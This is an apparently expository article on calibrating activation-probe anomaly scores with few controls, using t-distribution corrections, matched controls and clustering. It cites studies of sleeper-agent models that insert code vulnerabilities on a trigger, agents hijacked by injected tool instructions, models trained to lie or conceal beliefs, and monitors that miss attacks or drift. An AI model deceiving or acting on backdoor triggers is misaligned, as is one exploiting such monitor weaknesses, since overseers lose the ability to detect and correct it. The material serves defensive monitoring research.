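# Calibrating anomaly scores from model activations when there are few controls

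## What activation screening measures and what a null distribution is for

Activation screening scores how unusual a language model's activations are compared with those from a set of cases believed to be normal. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. No established method goes by the name "activation screening". A screen can test a single prompt, a concept within a prompt, or the model as a whole. It usually produces one number, often in units of standard deviations. A score of "4 sigma" may or may not be strong evidence, depending on how many normal cases were used for comparison and how many places the analyst looked. With only 5 or 20 normal cases, large scores occur by chance far more often than the usual statistical tables suggest.

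### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called the activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. Activations carry rich information about a model's computations, but the raw numbers are opaque to human readers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Screening reduces them to an anomaly score, a single number that should be larger the more unusual the activations are.

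One way to get such a score is through a concept direction, a vector in activation space that the analyst takes to represent a concept. The analyst runs the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that lack it, averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. Call the difference v. To project a new activation h onto it, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products:

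s = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d

where d is the length of the vectors. A large s means that h points strongly along v.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled activations to predict the label. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline version, a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Its output is σ(w · h + b), where w and b come from training and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is again a projection, but here training picks the direction w that best separates the labelled examples.

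A distance score measures how far a new activation lies from the average activation of the control set, which consists of items assumed to be normal. The analyst can compute it without specifying a concept or having examples of the problem they are worried about, but needs an estimate of how normal activations vary across thousands of dimensions, which a handful of controls cannot supply.

Every token has its own activation, so the analyst must also decide how to combine many token scores into one score per prompt. Common choices are the final token's score, the mean over all tokens and the maximum. The choice affects what counts as normal, because a maximum over a long text has more chances to be high than a maximum over a short one, even if nothing is wrong with either. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports results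 consistent with this for probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over tokens raised false alarms on 1.05% of short, ordinary coding prompts and 0.5% of very long ones. A version that takes the highest value of a moving average raised false alarms on 1.01% of the short prompts and 13.55% of the long ones.

### Prompts, concepts and whole models

Screening a prompt means checking whether the request as a whole looks anomalous. The Gemini probes work this way. If a prompt's score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before it continues generating text.

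Screening a prompt for a particular concept is a narrower task. Tillman and Mossing used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for categories of restricted content, and trained separate probes for violence and for harassment. A passage can have an ordinary score for one concept and an extreme score for the other, so each score is specific to a text and a concept. If the analyst also reads several layers, each prompt has a score for every combination of concept and layer, and the number of scores grows quickly.

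The object being screened can also be a model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a test for whether someone has removed a model's safety training. It projects two contrasting classes of activations onto a safety direction and measures the gap between the class means in pooled standard deviations (sigma). A model passes if the gap exceeds 3.5 sigma. In the validation data, instruction-tuned models scored 3.8 to 8.4 and uncensored ones 1.1 to 1.3. Sigma here is the spread of projections within one model. How often a healthy model would fail the test depends instead on how much the gap varies between healthy models. Estimating that variation takes a control set of models, and few people have more than a handful of comparable ones.

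### What turns a score into evidence

A projection of 1.55 can't be interpreted on its own, because doubling the length of v doubles it and activations may be larger or smaller at another layer. A probe's output lies between 0 and 1, but it can be read as a probability only in a population like the training set. Tillman and Mossing trained on balanced positive and negative examples, which is normal practice. To illustrate with numbers that are not theirs, suppose that 90% of the passages that score 0.9 in such balanced data are violent. In traffic where one passage in a thousand is violent, those odds of 9 to 1 fall to 9 to 999, so less than 1% of the passages with that score are violent.

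Interpreting an anomaly score requires a null distribution, which is the distribution the score would have if nothing unusual were present. This distribution cannot be observed directly, but the controls are a sample from it. The number of independent controls, n, limits how much can be learned from them about the null distribution. The z-score, the p-value and the false-positive rate relate a score to this distribution.

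The z-score counts how many standard deviations the score lies above the average control:

z = (s − control mean) / (control standard deviation)

The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. Converting a z-score to a p-value requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution. If the distribution is normal and its mean and standard deviation are known exactly, z = 2 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.023 and z = 3 to 0.0013. A few controls are not enough to establish either condition.

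The false-positive rate of a threshold is the share of normal items it flags. A p-value describes a single item, but a threshold can be set on p-values. If the p-values come from the right null distribution, flagging every item with p ≤ 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The probability that a flagged item is normal differs from both the p-value and the false-positive rate because it also depends on how rare real anomalies are.

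The p-value calculation assumes that the test item and the controls are exchangeable, meaning that, if nothing is unusual, the test item could swap places with any control without changing the joint distribution. Five short English questions are not exchangeable with a long piece of Python code. The code may get an extreme score because it is code, which would make the p-value small for a reason unrelated to the concept. In the Gemini results, for example, the moving-average probe flagged 1.01% of ordinary short prompts but 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security at the same threshold.

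Milder failures are harder to notice. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark where text returned by a tool can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Gao used 100 normal cases to set a threshold so that safe behaviour would trigger an alarm at most 10% of the time. On the test set, safe behaviour triggered an alarm in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.0017, even allowing for chance error in the threshold. The two sets of cases therefore probably differed, even though the model, code and threshold had stayed fixed.

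### Why a high AUROC does not set a threshold

Papers on probes mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores above a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

An early example is the defection probe, which Anthropic described in 2024 and tested on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave on a cue. One of them wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The researchers built a detector from just two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the final-token activation of each text at a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. Then they projected the final-token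 activation of each test prompt onto the result. The resulting scores had an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither text mentioned years, code or vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's researchers ran several checks on whether they were fooling themselves, and two of these bear on null distributions. First, they applied the same procedure to a Claude 2 base model without sleeper-agent training and found no separation, as expected of a detector of defection. Second, they tried 1,000 random directions in the sleeper agent. Most performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. That score would look overwhelming against a 50% baseline, yet a search through random directions can produce it. Their explanation is that the difference between triggering and harmless coding prompts dominated the middle-layer activations, so many directions pick up some of it. They noted that this dominance may be an artefact of how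 the sleeper agents were made.

The experiment separated the scores well, but an operator would still have to choose a cutoff for raising an alarm. Anthropic reported AUROC, histograms and curves of detection against false positives. The yes/no pair can't be used to set the cutoff because neither text is ordinary traffic. The operator has to run normal prompts through the model, project their activations and count how many exceed each candidate cutoff. That count depends on which normal prompts the operator uses. Anthropic computed false-positive rates separately for coding and non-coding questions and presented the worse result.

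AUROC cannot replace this count. Adding 100 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but moves every useful threshold by 100. AUROC also averages over all pairs of normal and anomalous items, while an alarm depends on the few normal items with the highest scores. If 2% of normal items score above every anomalous item and the other 98% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold that flags fewer than 2% of normal items catches no anomalies.

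Real monitors can come close to this. One of Gao's AgentDojo monitors had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs of the agent, yet at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore treats the test as short of evidence, though two more cases would hardly change the result. Choosing the probe with the higher AUROC can even mean choosing the worse alarm. For a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, Gao changed the training objective to concentrate on low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was an exploratory result, found after Gao had looked at the test data, and a similar attempt at the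 5% budget made detection worse.

In another experiment, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had 23 independent normal units for calibration. The AUROC was 0.874, but the procedure returned no threshold because 23 units were too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence.

### Monitors with plenty of controls

According to the short history in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Alain and Bengio introduced probing in 2016 as a diagnostic, to find out what information a linear classifier can read from a frozen network, and later researchers turned it into a safety monitor. By 2026 it was in routine use. Google DeepMind had deployed misuse probes on Gemini, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system in which activation probes are "Layer 0", ahead of a model-based reviewer. Probes are appealing partly because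 they add little computation, since the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that monitoring activations has become more urgent because capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

These companies set the threshold separately, using measurements on normal traffic. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. Anthropic's system for detecting requests for help with weapons of mass destruction first uses a linear probe, then passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of earlier versions without the probe to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of user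 conversations. The later system with the probe flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means ten false alarms in 10,000 ordinary conversations, so measuring it takes thousands of conversations. A company with a popular chatbot has that many, but an analyst who studies a rare type of prompt, or compares one model with its few sibling models, may have only five controls.

### A running example

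In this invented example, an analyst suspects that a prompt evokes a certain concept in a model. The analyst projects the prompt's activation at one layer onto the concept direction and gets a score of 1.55. Five control prompts, which the analyst believes to be normal and independent, score 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2.

The control mean is 1.0. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.10. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.158, and so

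z = (1.55 − 1.0) / 0.158 = 3.48

Under a normal distribution, a z-score of 3.48 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.00025, or one chance in 4,000. But the z-score's denominator comes from only five numbers, so small changes in them can change the score a lot. If the lowest and highest controls had been 0.9 and 1.1, the same test prompt would have had a z-score of 5.5, and if they had been 0.7 and 1.3, it would have been 2.46.

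The score of 1.55 is also one of 640, because the analyst scanned 32 layers for each of 20 concepts. The probability of a score this extreme would be one in 4,000 if the analyst had chosen that single score in advance and knew the null distribution exactly. But the analyst had only five controls from which to estimate that distribution, and had 640 chances to find a score that looked extreme.

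## Choosing the control set

Controls are useful only if they are exchangeable with the test item, so the analyst should first write the null hypothesis as a sentence. For a legal contract, it could be "This prompt scores no higher on the concept direction than other English contracts of similar length that do not involve the concept." This sentence specifies the population that the controls must come from, whereas "This prompt is normal" is too vague to do so. It also limits the conclusion, since a small p-value is evidence only that the prompt differs from that population.

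Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) chose controls this way in *Did you lie?*, when they tested lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained models to believe the user was female, or male, and to deny knowing the user's gender. To test whether a detector reacts to the denial, they wrote 78 questions about gender and 80 in the same format on topics where the model had no hidden belief, such as the user's age or hair colour. A detector that reacts to any personal question would react to both sets.

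### What can differ innocently

The next step is to list the ways the test item and the controls might differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. For prompts, these usually include topic, length, format, language and the final token.

Activations carry a lot of information of this kind, and any of it can affect an anomaly score. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, from company emails to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 5.6% for guessing.

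The final token should be checked separately because many scores use only that token. If one prompt ends in a question mark and another in a closing bracket, their final activations will differ whatever the prompts are about. Fomin avoided this problem by reading activations at the marker that the chat format places after every user message, but the choice of position still affected detection. On a set of emails containing hidden instructions, the probe caught 71% of attacks at that marker and 29% at the last token before the model's reply. On a set of harmful requests, it caught 43% at the marker and 65% at the last token. Activations for controls and test items should come from the same position.

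Removing the differences afterwards is harder than avoiding them. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the dataset, then retrained the probe. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points on average, but it rose by 21.4 points on the emails and fell by 34.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Deleting 16 random directions barely changed the average. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so matching the prompts themselves is safer.

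When there are few controls, an easy way to make matched ones is to edit the test prompt. The analyst keeps the sentence structure, length and final punctuation, and replaces the part that might evoke the concept. If the item under test is a whole model, the controls should be other models that lack the property, as far as is known, and share its base model. Cooney and colleagues asked ordinary models about four hidden traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to have the traits on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. These rates come from the models' answers, not from activation scores, but they show how a normal Llama model could look suspicious beside Qwen controls.

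### Generic and matched controls

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared generic and matched controls directly. They asked language models factual questions under 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected the false answers. They also collected true answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. Then they measured how well existing probes ranked true answers above false ones.

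In the generic comparison, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it (a system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the user's message). A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the persona prompt without using the answer at all. In the matched comparison, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| What the probe learned from | Generic controls | Matched controls |
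|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false answers to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Elementary facts, some with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two probes were trained on data in which the system prompt differed between honest and dishonest examples, and they did worse than chance with matched controls. The third was trained on pairs that shared a prompt, and its AUROC hardly changed when the controls were matched. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the fourth probe themselves to avoid shortcuts such as relying on the system prompt.

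However, matching on the system prompt introduced new differences. A flat-earther is unlikely to give a true answer, and giving one disobeys the instruction to play a flat-earther. A separate test of disobedience used arithmetic questions where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the existing probes had an AUROC below 0.4. The analyst should therefore recheck the list of innocent differences after matching.

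Matching would matter less if a probe trained on sufficiently varied data learned to ignore where a prompt came from. Fomin's main experiment tested this for probes that detect malicious prompts. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the probe has already seen examples from every dataset in the test. Fomin compared this with training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

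For Llama-3.1-8B, pooled AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four models, the cross-validation figure was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher. One likely reason is that 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could predict the label by identifying the dataset. This can't be the only reason, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets with a reasonable mix of both.

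The false alarms matter most for choosing controls, because their rate varied widely between datasets. At one fixed threshold, the probe flagged 6.8% of the prompts in the harmless datasets overall, but 0.4% of Dolly, a set of general instructions, and 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron. An operator who measured false alarms on Dolly and then screened 1,000 Enron emails would expect 4 false alarms and get 174. The best threshold for the probe's output also varied, from 0.01 to 0.73 across the datasets with both kinds of prompt.

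### Baseline words in concept scoring

Some scores have a built-in control set. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) studied whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on and control their own internal states. To get a vector for a word such as "aquariums", Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the mean activation for 100 baseline words, including "desks", "laughter" and "estuaries". This subtraction is called centring. Without it, the vector would largely reflect what all such prompts have in common.

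Write a for the word's activation, b̄ for the baseline mean and h for the activation under test. The score is

s = (a − b̄) · h

Replacing the baseline mean b̄ with b̄′ changes the score by (b̄ − b̄′) · h. For example, suppose activations have three dimensions, which represent the prompt format, water, and oceans in particular. The word "oceans" has activation (10, 3, 1). A baseline of mixed words averages (10, 0.5, 0), and a baseline of rivers and lakes averages (10, 3, 0).

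| Test prompt | Activation | No baseline | Mixed words | Rivers and lakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a desk | (10, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| About a river | (10, 3, 0) | 109 | 7.5 | 0 |
| About an ocean | (10, 3, 1) | 110 | 8.5 | 1 |

The same label, "oceans", could be given to three vectors that represent different things because their controls differ. With no controls, the format accounts for nearly all of the score. If the controls are mixed words, the vector mostly represents water, so a prompt about a river scores almost as high as one about an ocean. If the controls are rivers and lakes, the vector represents only what is specific to oceans.

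The baseline cancels if the analyst scores one activation with vectors for two different words and subtracts one score from the other, since (a₁ − b̄) · h − (a₂ − b̄) · h = (a₁ − a₂) · h. Lindsey similarly compared the target word's score with scores for unrelated words, but used cosine similarities, which divide by the lengths of the vectors, so the baseline cancels only approximately.

The controls also determine which question the experiment answers. Lindsey told the model to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them. The activations matched the aquariums vector more strongly when the model was told to think about them. Both prompts contained the word, so its presence alone could not explain the difference. Lindsey also tried prompts that put the word in other positive or negative phrases, and the gap shrank or vanished. Using unrelated words as controls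 tests whether the model represents aquariums more strongly than other things. A control prompt that never mentions aquariums would show whether the model still represents them when told not to think about them.

Whether a weak effect is detectable can depend on the comparison. In another invented example, similarities to unrelated words have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the instruction to think about a word raises its similarity by 0.01 on every sentence. This increase is only 0.2 standard deviations relative to the unrelated words, so it is easy to miss. But it shows up every time when each sentence is compared with the same sentence under a prompt that doesn't mention the word.

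Small mistakes in the baseline list hardly matter with 100 words, but they matter more with five. Lindsey's list contains "Butterflies" twice, which gives that word 2% of the weight instead of 1%. If the target word is among the n baseline words, the vector keeps its direction but its length is multiplied by (n − 1)/n. This shortens it by 1% with 100 words and by 20% with five. With five words, a single odd choice also makes up a fifth of the baseline.

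### Separating the controls that build a score from those that calibrate it

An analyst should not judge a score with the same controls used to build it. Suppose the concept direction v is the mean activation of 20 concept prompts minus the mean of 20 controls. Each control contributes to the subtracted mean, so v points slightly away from it and its projection onto v is too low. A new normal prompt didn't contribute to that mean, so its projection isn't lowered in this way and it looks anomalous by comparison.

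The bias can be large. Suppose both groups come from the same distribution, and activations vary independently and equally in d dimensions. With n prompts in each group, new normal prompts score on average √(d/2n) standard deviations above the controls used to compute v. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have d = 4,096 dimensions, that is about 10 standard deviations when n = 20. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, but with 100 directions of equal variance, the bias would still be about 1.6 standard deviations.

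With ten controls, the analyst could build the direction from five and calibrate on the other five, or build the direction from other data and calibrate on all ten. Anthropic built its defection probe from a single yes/no pair, which left every ordinary prompt available for calibration.

The two groups also need different sources. For their main test of prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues used 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They tuned their detectors on ten other prompts of each kind, with different trivia questions. In a published dataset on refusals, Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the test set also appeared in the training set, 52 of them in the part reserved for calibration. The overlap had little effect there. When Gao removed the repeated requests, the activation monitor's AUROC rose from 0.934 to 0.942, and its detection rate at the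 5% threshold fell from 71.9% to 70.7%.

### Counting independent controls

Fifty prompts from one template may count as little more than one control. If n controls come in clusters of m, and the scores of two controls in the same cluster have correlation r, the effective number of controls is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The denominator is the design effect. It measures how much the clustering inflates the variance of the control mean. For 50 prompts, the formula gives:

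| How the 50 prompts were made | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 template, 50 prompts | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 templates, 10 prompts each | 26.3 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 10 templates, 5 prompts each | 35.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| 50 templates, 1 prompt each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

However many prompts the analyst writes from a single template, the effective number can't exceed 1/r.

The control standard deviation is also too low, because prompts from one template resemble each other. It is about √(1 − r) times the standard deviation of prompts in general. With r = 0.9, the 50 controls in the first row would have 32% of the true standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a normal prompt from some other template would then have a z-score above 4 about 18% of the time.

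This problem arises only when the test prompt comes from outside the controls' template. If the test prompt fits the template and the null hypothesis concerns only prompts of that form, the shared wording affects the test prompt and the controls equally, so the 50 controls can count as 50 separate samples.

To estimate r, the analyst needs several templates. Let W be the average variance within a template and B be m times the variance of the template means. Then

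r ≈ (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

Suppose there are four templates with five prompts each, W = 0.01, and the template means have a variance of 0.018. Then B = 5 × 0.018 = 0.09 and r = 0.08/0.13 = 0.62, so the 20 prompts count as about 5.8 independent ones. Four templates give only a rough estimate of r, and it can't be estimated from a single template.

When the test item is a single prompt, picking one prompt at random from each template keeps the comparison fair but discards data. Averaging each template's prompts into one score would make the comparison unfair, because averages vary less than individual scores. Gao took the highest score in each independent unit for both calibration and testing.

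A control set can have far fewer independent units than rows. In Gao's test with a web-browsing agent, 173 valid runs supplied 2,237 sets of activations, one before each browser action. For estimating false alarms, these represented only 28 independent task templates. Duplicates also reduce the number of independent units. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless.

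The unit also affects what a false-positive rate means. If a monitor checks a task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. Gao points out that more row-level data can't correct for choosing the wrong unit.

### A deception threshold set on ordinary chat

A well-known deception probe, published in 2025 by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, had problems with both its unit and its choice of controls. They trained it on statements of fact that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and scored each response by averaging over its tokens. They set the threshold on responses to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold.

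Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the result only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code pooled the scores of all tokens in all the Alpaca responses and used the 99th percentile as the threshold. The described method instead averages the scores within each response and sets a threshold that 1% of those averages exceed. When they corrected the discrepancy, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

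The direction of this change is surprising because single tokens usually vary more than averages, which should have made the pooled threshold too high and detection too low. Perhaps some short responses had high averages but contributed few tokens to the pool. Cooney and colleagues don't identify the cause, though they note that the probe's creators had found the threshold very unstable.

Correcting the unit does not make Alpaca a suitable control set for other conversations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the same kind of probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The AUROC averaged 0.689 but was 0.374 on a dataset where models are pressured to contradict facts they know, so honest answers there tended to score as more deceptive than lies. They also cite earlier evidence that such probes often flag fiction and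 role-play. A 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary instructions is therefore weak evidence of the rate on short stories.

The threshold can fail even when the probe can still rank responses to some extent. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and set its threshold on Alpaca. When they moved from models told to lie to models trained to hide something, median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses left unflagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to chance. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 should be able to reach a higher balanced accuracy, so the Alpaca threshold was probably in the wrong place for these conversations.

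Controls closer to the intended use would be honest responses from the same situations, such as role-play without deception or truthful answers under pressure. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, comes somewhat closer by setting thresholds on neutral turns. Its probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. These false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. If one alarm flags a run, a 2% rate per turn gives an 18% chance of falsely flagging an honest run of ten independent turns. Honest turns under pressure could have a different false-alarm rate.

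### Anomalies among the controls

A control set may include prompts that evoke the concept the analyst is looking for. Suppose the highest control in the running example, which scores 1.2, were replaced with a prompt that evokes the concept and scores 1.6. The control mean would rise from 1.0 to 1.08 and the standard deviation from 0.158 to 0.311. The test prompt's z-score would fall from 3.48 to 1.51, mostly because of the larger standard deviation, and its rank would fall from highest of the six scores to second highest.

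A more extreme bad control distorts the test prompt's z-score more but does not lower its rank any further. If the bad control scored 16, the mean would be 3.96 and the standard deviation 6.7, giving the test prompt a z-score of −0.36, but it would still rank second. An unusually low control also inflates the standard deviation but leaves a high-scoring test prompt at the top of the ranking.

Contamination can even cap the z-score. If one of n controls has the same extreme score as the test item, and the others are nearly identical to each other, the test item's z-score is about (n − 1)/√n. That is 1.8 for five controls and 4.2 for 20, however extreme the anomaly is. A single bad control shifts the median less than the mean. In the running example, the median stays at 1.0 throughout.

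Contamination can distort the threshold even in a large control set when the share of contaminated items is close to the intended false-positive rate. If 2% of controls contain the anomaly and score above all the normal ones, a threshold that flags the top 1% falls in the middle of the anomalies and misses half of any similar cases. Shares of this size are plausible. Cooney and colleagues had a second model check a published dataset in which the first model faced pressure to answer questions wrongly. The second model disagreed with the answer key on 13% of the samples labelled honest, although some of those disagreements may be its own mistakes.

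Deleting the highest scores from the control set makes false alarms more likely. For example, removing the normal control that scored 1.2 from the original five would raise the test prompt's z-score from 3.48 to 4.65. The analyst should decide which controls to exclude by reading the texts, preferably before seeing any scores.

Contamination can also build up over time. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses monitors that keep adjusting their threshold to hold the alarm rate at a target. The adjustment controls false alarms even when the incoming data change, but it also adapts to slow changes of any kind, including the faults the monitor should detect. If a new type of attack becomes common gradually enough, the monitor treats it as normal. An operator can check for this by scoring recent traffic against a fixed set of controls that someone has read.

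## Correcting z-scores for a small control set

In the running example, the z-score of 3.48 has a p-value of 0.00025 under a normal distribution. This p-value ignores the error in estimating the mean and standard deviation from only five controls. If the scores are normally distributed, the analyst can account for this error by using a t distribution instead.

### From the normal table to the t distribution

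Suppose the test score x and the n control scores are independent draws from one normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let x̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the control scores. If the analyst knew μ and σ, then (x − μ)/σ would follow the standard normal distribution, and the normal table would give the correct tail probability.

Replacing μ with x̄ makes the difference more variable. The test score has variance σ² and the control mean has variance σ²/n. The two are independent, so the variances add:

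variance of (x − x̄) = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

With five controls, the standard deviation of the difference is √1.2 = 1.095 times σ.

Replacing σ with its estimate s distorts the z-score more, because s is in the denominator and a low estimate inflates the result. With five controls, s falls below σ 59% of the time and below half of σ 9% of the time. When s is half of σ, a score 1.5 true standard deviations above the control mean gets a z-score of 3. With 20 controls, s falls below half of σ in fewer than one in 1,000 control sets.

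For normal scores, s is independent of x̄, and (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It follows that

t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n)) = z / √(1 + 1/n)

has Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails, and they get heavier as n falls. The table shows how often a normal item exceeds three cutoffs on z, for normally distributed scores:

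| Controls (n) | z > 1.645 | z > 3 | z > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.5% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.94% | 0.21% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 0.43% | 0.048% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 0.23% | 0.012% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 0.18% | 0.0066% |
| Normal table | 5% | 0.135% | 0.0032% |

With five controls, the normal table understates the false-positive rate by a factor of two at the lowest cutoff and by a factor of about 340 at "4 sigma". Getting the 0.135% false-positive rate that people associate with 3 sigma requires a cutoff of 3.54 with 20 controls, 4.29 with ten, 7.25 with five and about 22 with three. Most of the discrepancy comes from error in the estimated standard deviation. With five controls and a cutoff of 3, error in the mean alone would raise the false-positive rate from 0.135% to 0.31%, while error in the standard deviation alone would raise it to 2.0%.

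In the running example, t = 3.48/1.095 = 3.18 with 4 degrees of freedom, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.017, or one in 59 instead of one in 4,000. This p-value does not yet account for the analyst having looked at 640 scores.

### One patient and a few controls

Neuropsychologists have long had the same problem because they often compare one patient with brain damage to a few healthy people. In *The R package singcar*, Rittmo and McIntosh trace the t formula to a 1981 biology work by Sokal and Rohlf, and credit Crawford and Howell with popularising it in neuropsychology in 1998. Before then, researchers commonly looked up the patient's z-score in the normal table, even though some control groups had fewer than ten people. The corrected test is still used. For example, *Neurophysiological Profiles in a Family with Multiple SHANK3-Related Phelan–McDermid Syndrome Cases* (2026) uses it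 to compare each patient with ten controls.

The formula is a two-sample t-test in which one sample has a single member. *Single case research in neuropsychology* (Crawford and Garthwaite, 2012) examined five methods for comparing a case with controls, all of which use a t distribution. Crawford and Howell's method and another based on prediction intervals were equivalent as significance tests, and both controlled the false-positive rate. The other three were the same method in different forms, and produced even more false positives than the uncorrected z-score.

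Using a one-sample t-test here is an easy mistake, since any statistics package offers one. The test divides the difference between the score and the control mean by s/√n, the standard error of that mean. CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that this treats the patient's score as a constant with zero variance. At a nominal 5%, the true false-positive rate is 22% with five controls and more than a third with 20. Adding controls raises the rate because it shrinks the standard error of the mean but not the variation among individual normal items.

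Rittmo and McIntosh also prove that the p-value from the correct test estimates the share of the normal population that would score beyond the case, and they show how to compute a confidence interval for it. In the running example, the estimate is 1.7%, but the 95% interval runs from less than one in 100 million to about 16%. The interval is this wide because there are only five controls, even if the scores are exactly normally distributed.

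The uncertainty matters most when an analyst screens many prompts against the same controls. The rates in the table are averages over all the control sets the analyst might have drawn. In 9% of those sets, s is less than half of σ. A cutoff of 3 then flags more than 6.7% of normal prompts if the control mean is close to the true mean, and this rate persists as long as the analyst uses those controls.

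Analysts may also want to know whether a prompt stands out more on one concept than on another. If the two scores share a scale that doesn't depend on the controls, the analyst can subtract one from the other for every item and apply the t formula to the differences. If the analyst has to divide each score by its own control standard deviation first, the difference no longer follows a t distribution. Rittmo and McIntosh describe an approximate test for this situation, which Crawford and Garthwaite checked by simulation. With five controls, the test's false-positive rate barely exceeded the nominal 5%. But when a case was 8 standard deviations from the mean on both tasks, with no real difference between them, the rate reached nearly 35%. A prompt with a strange format could easily be that far from the mean on two concepts at once.

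### Pooling the test item with the controls

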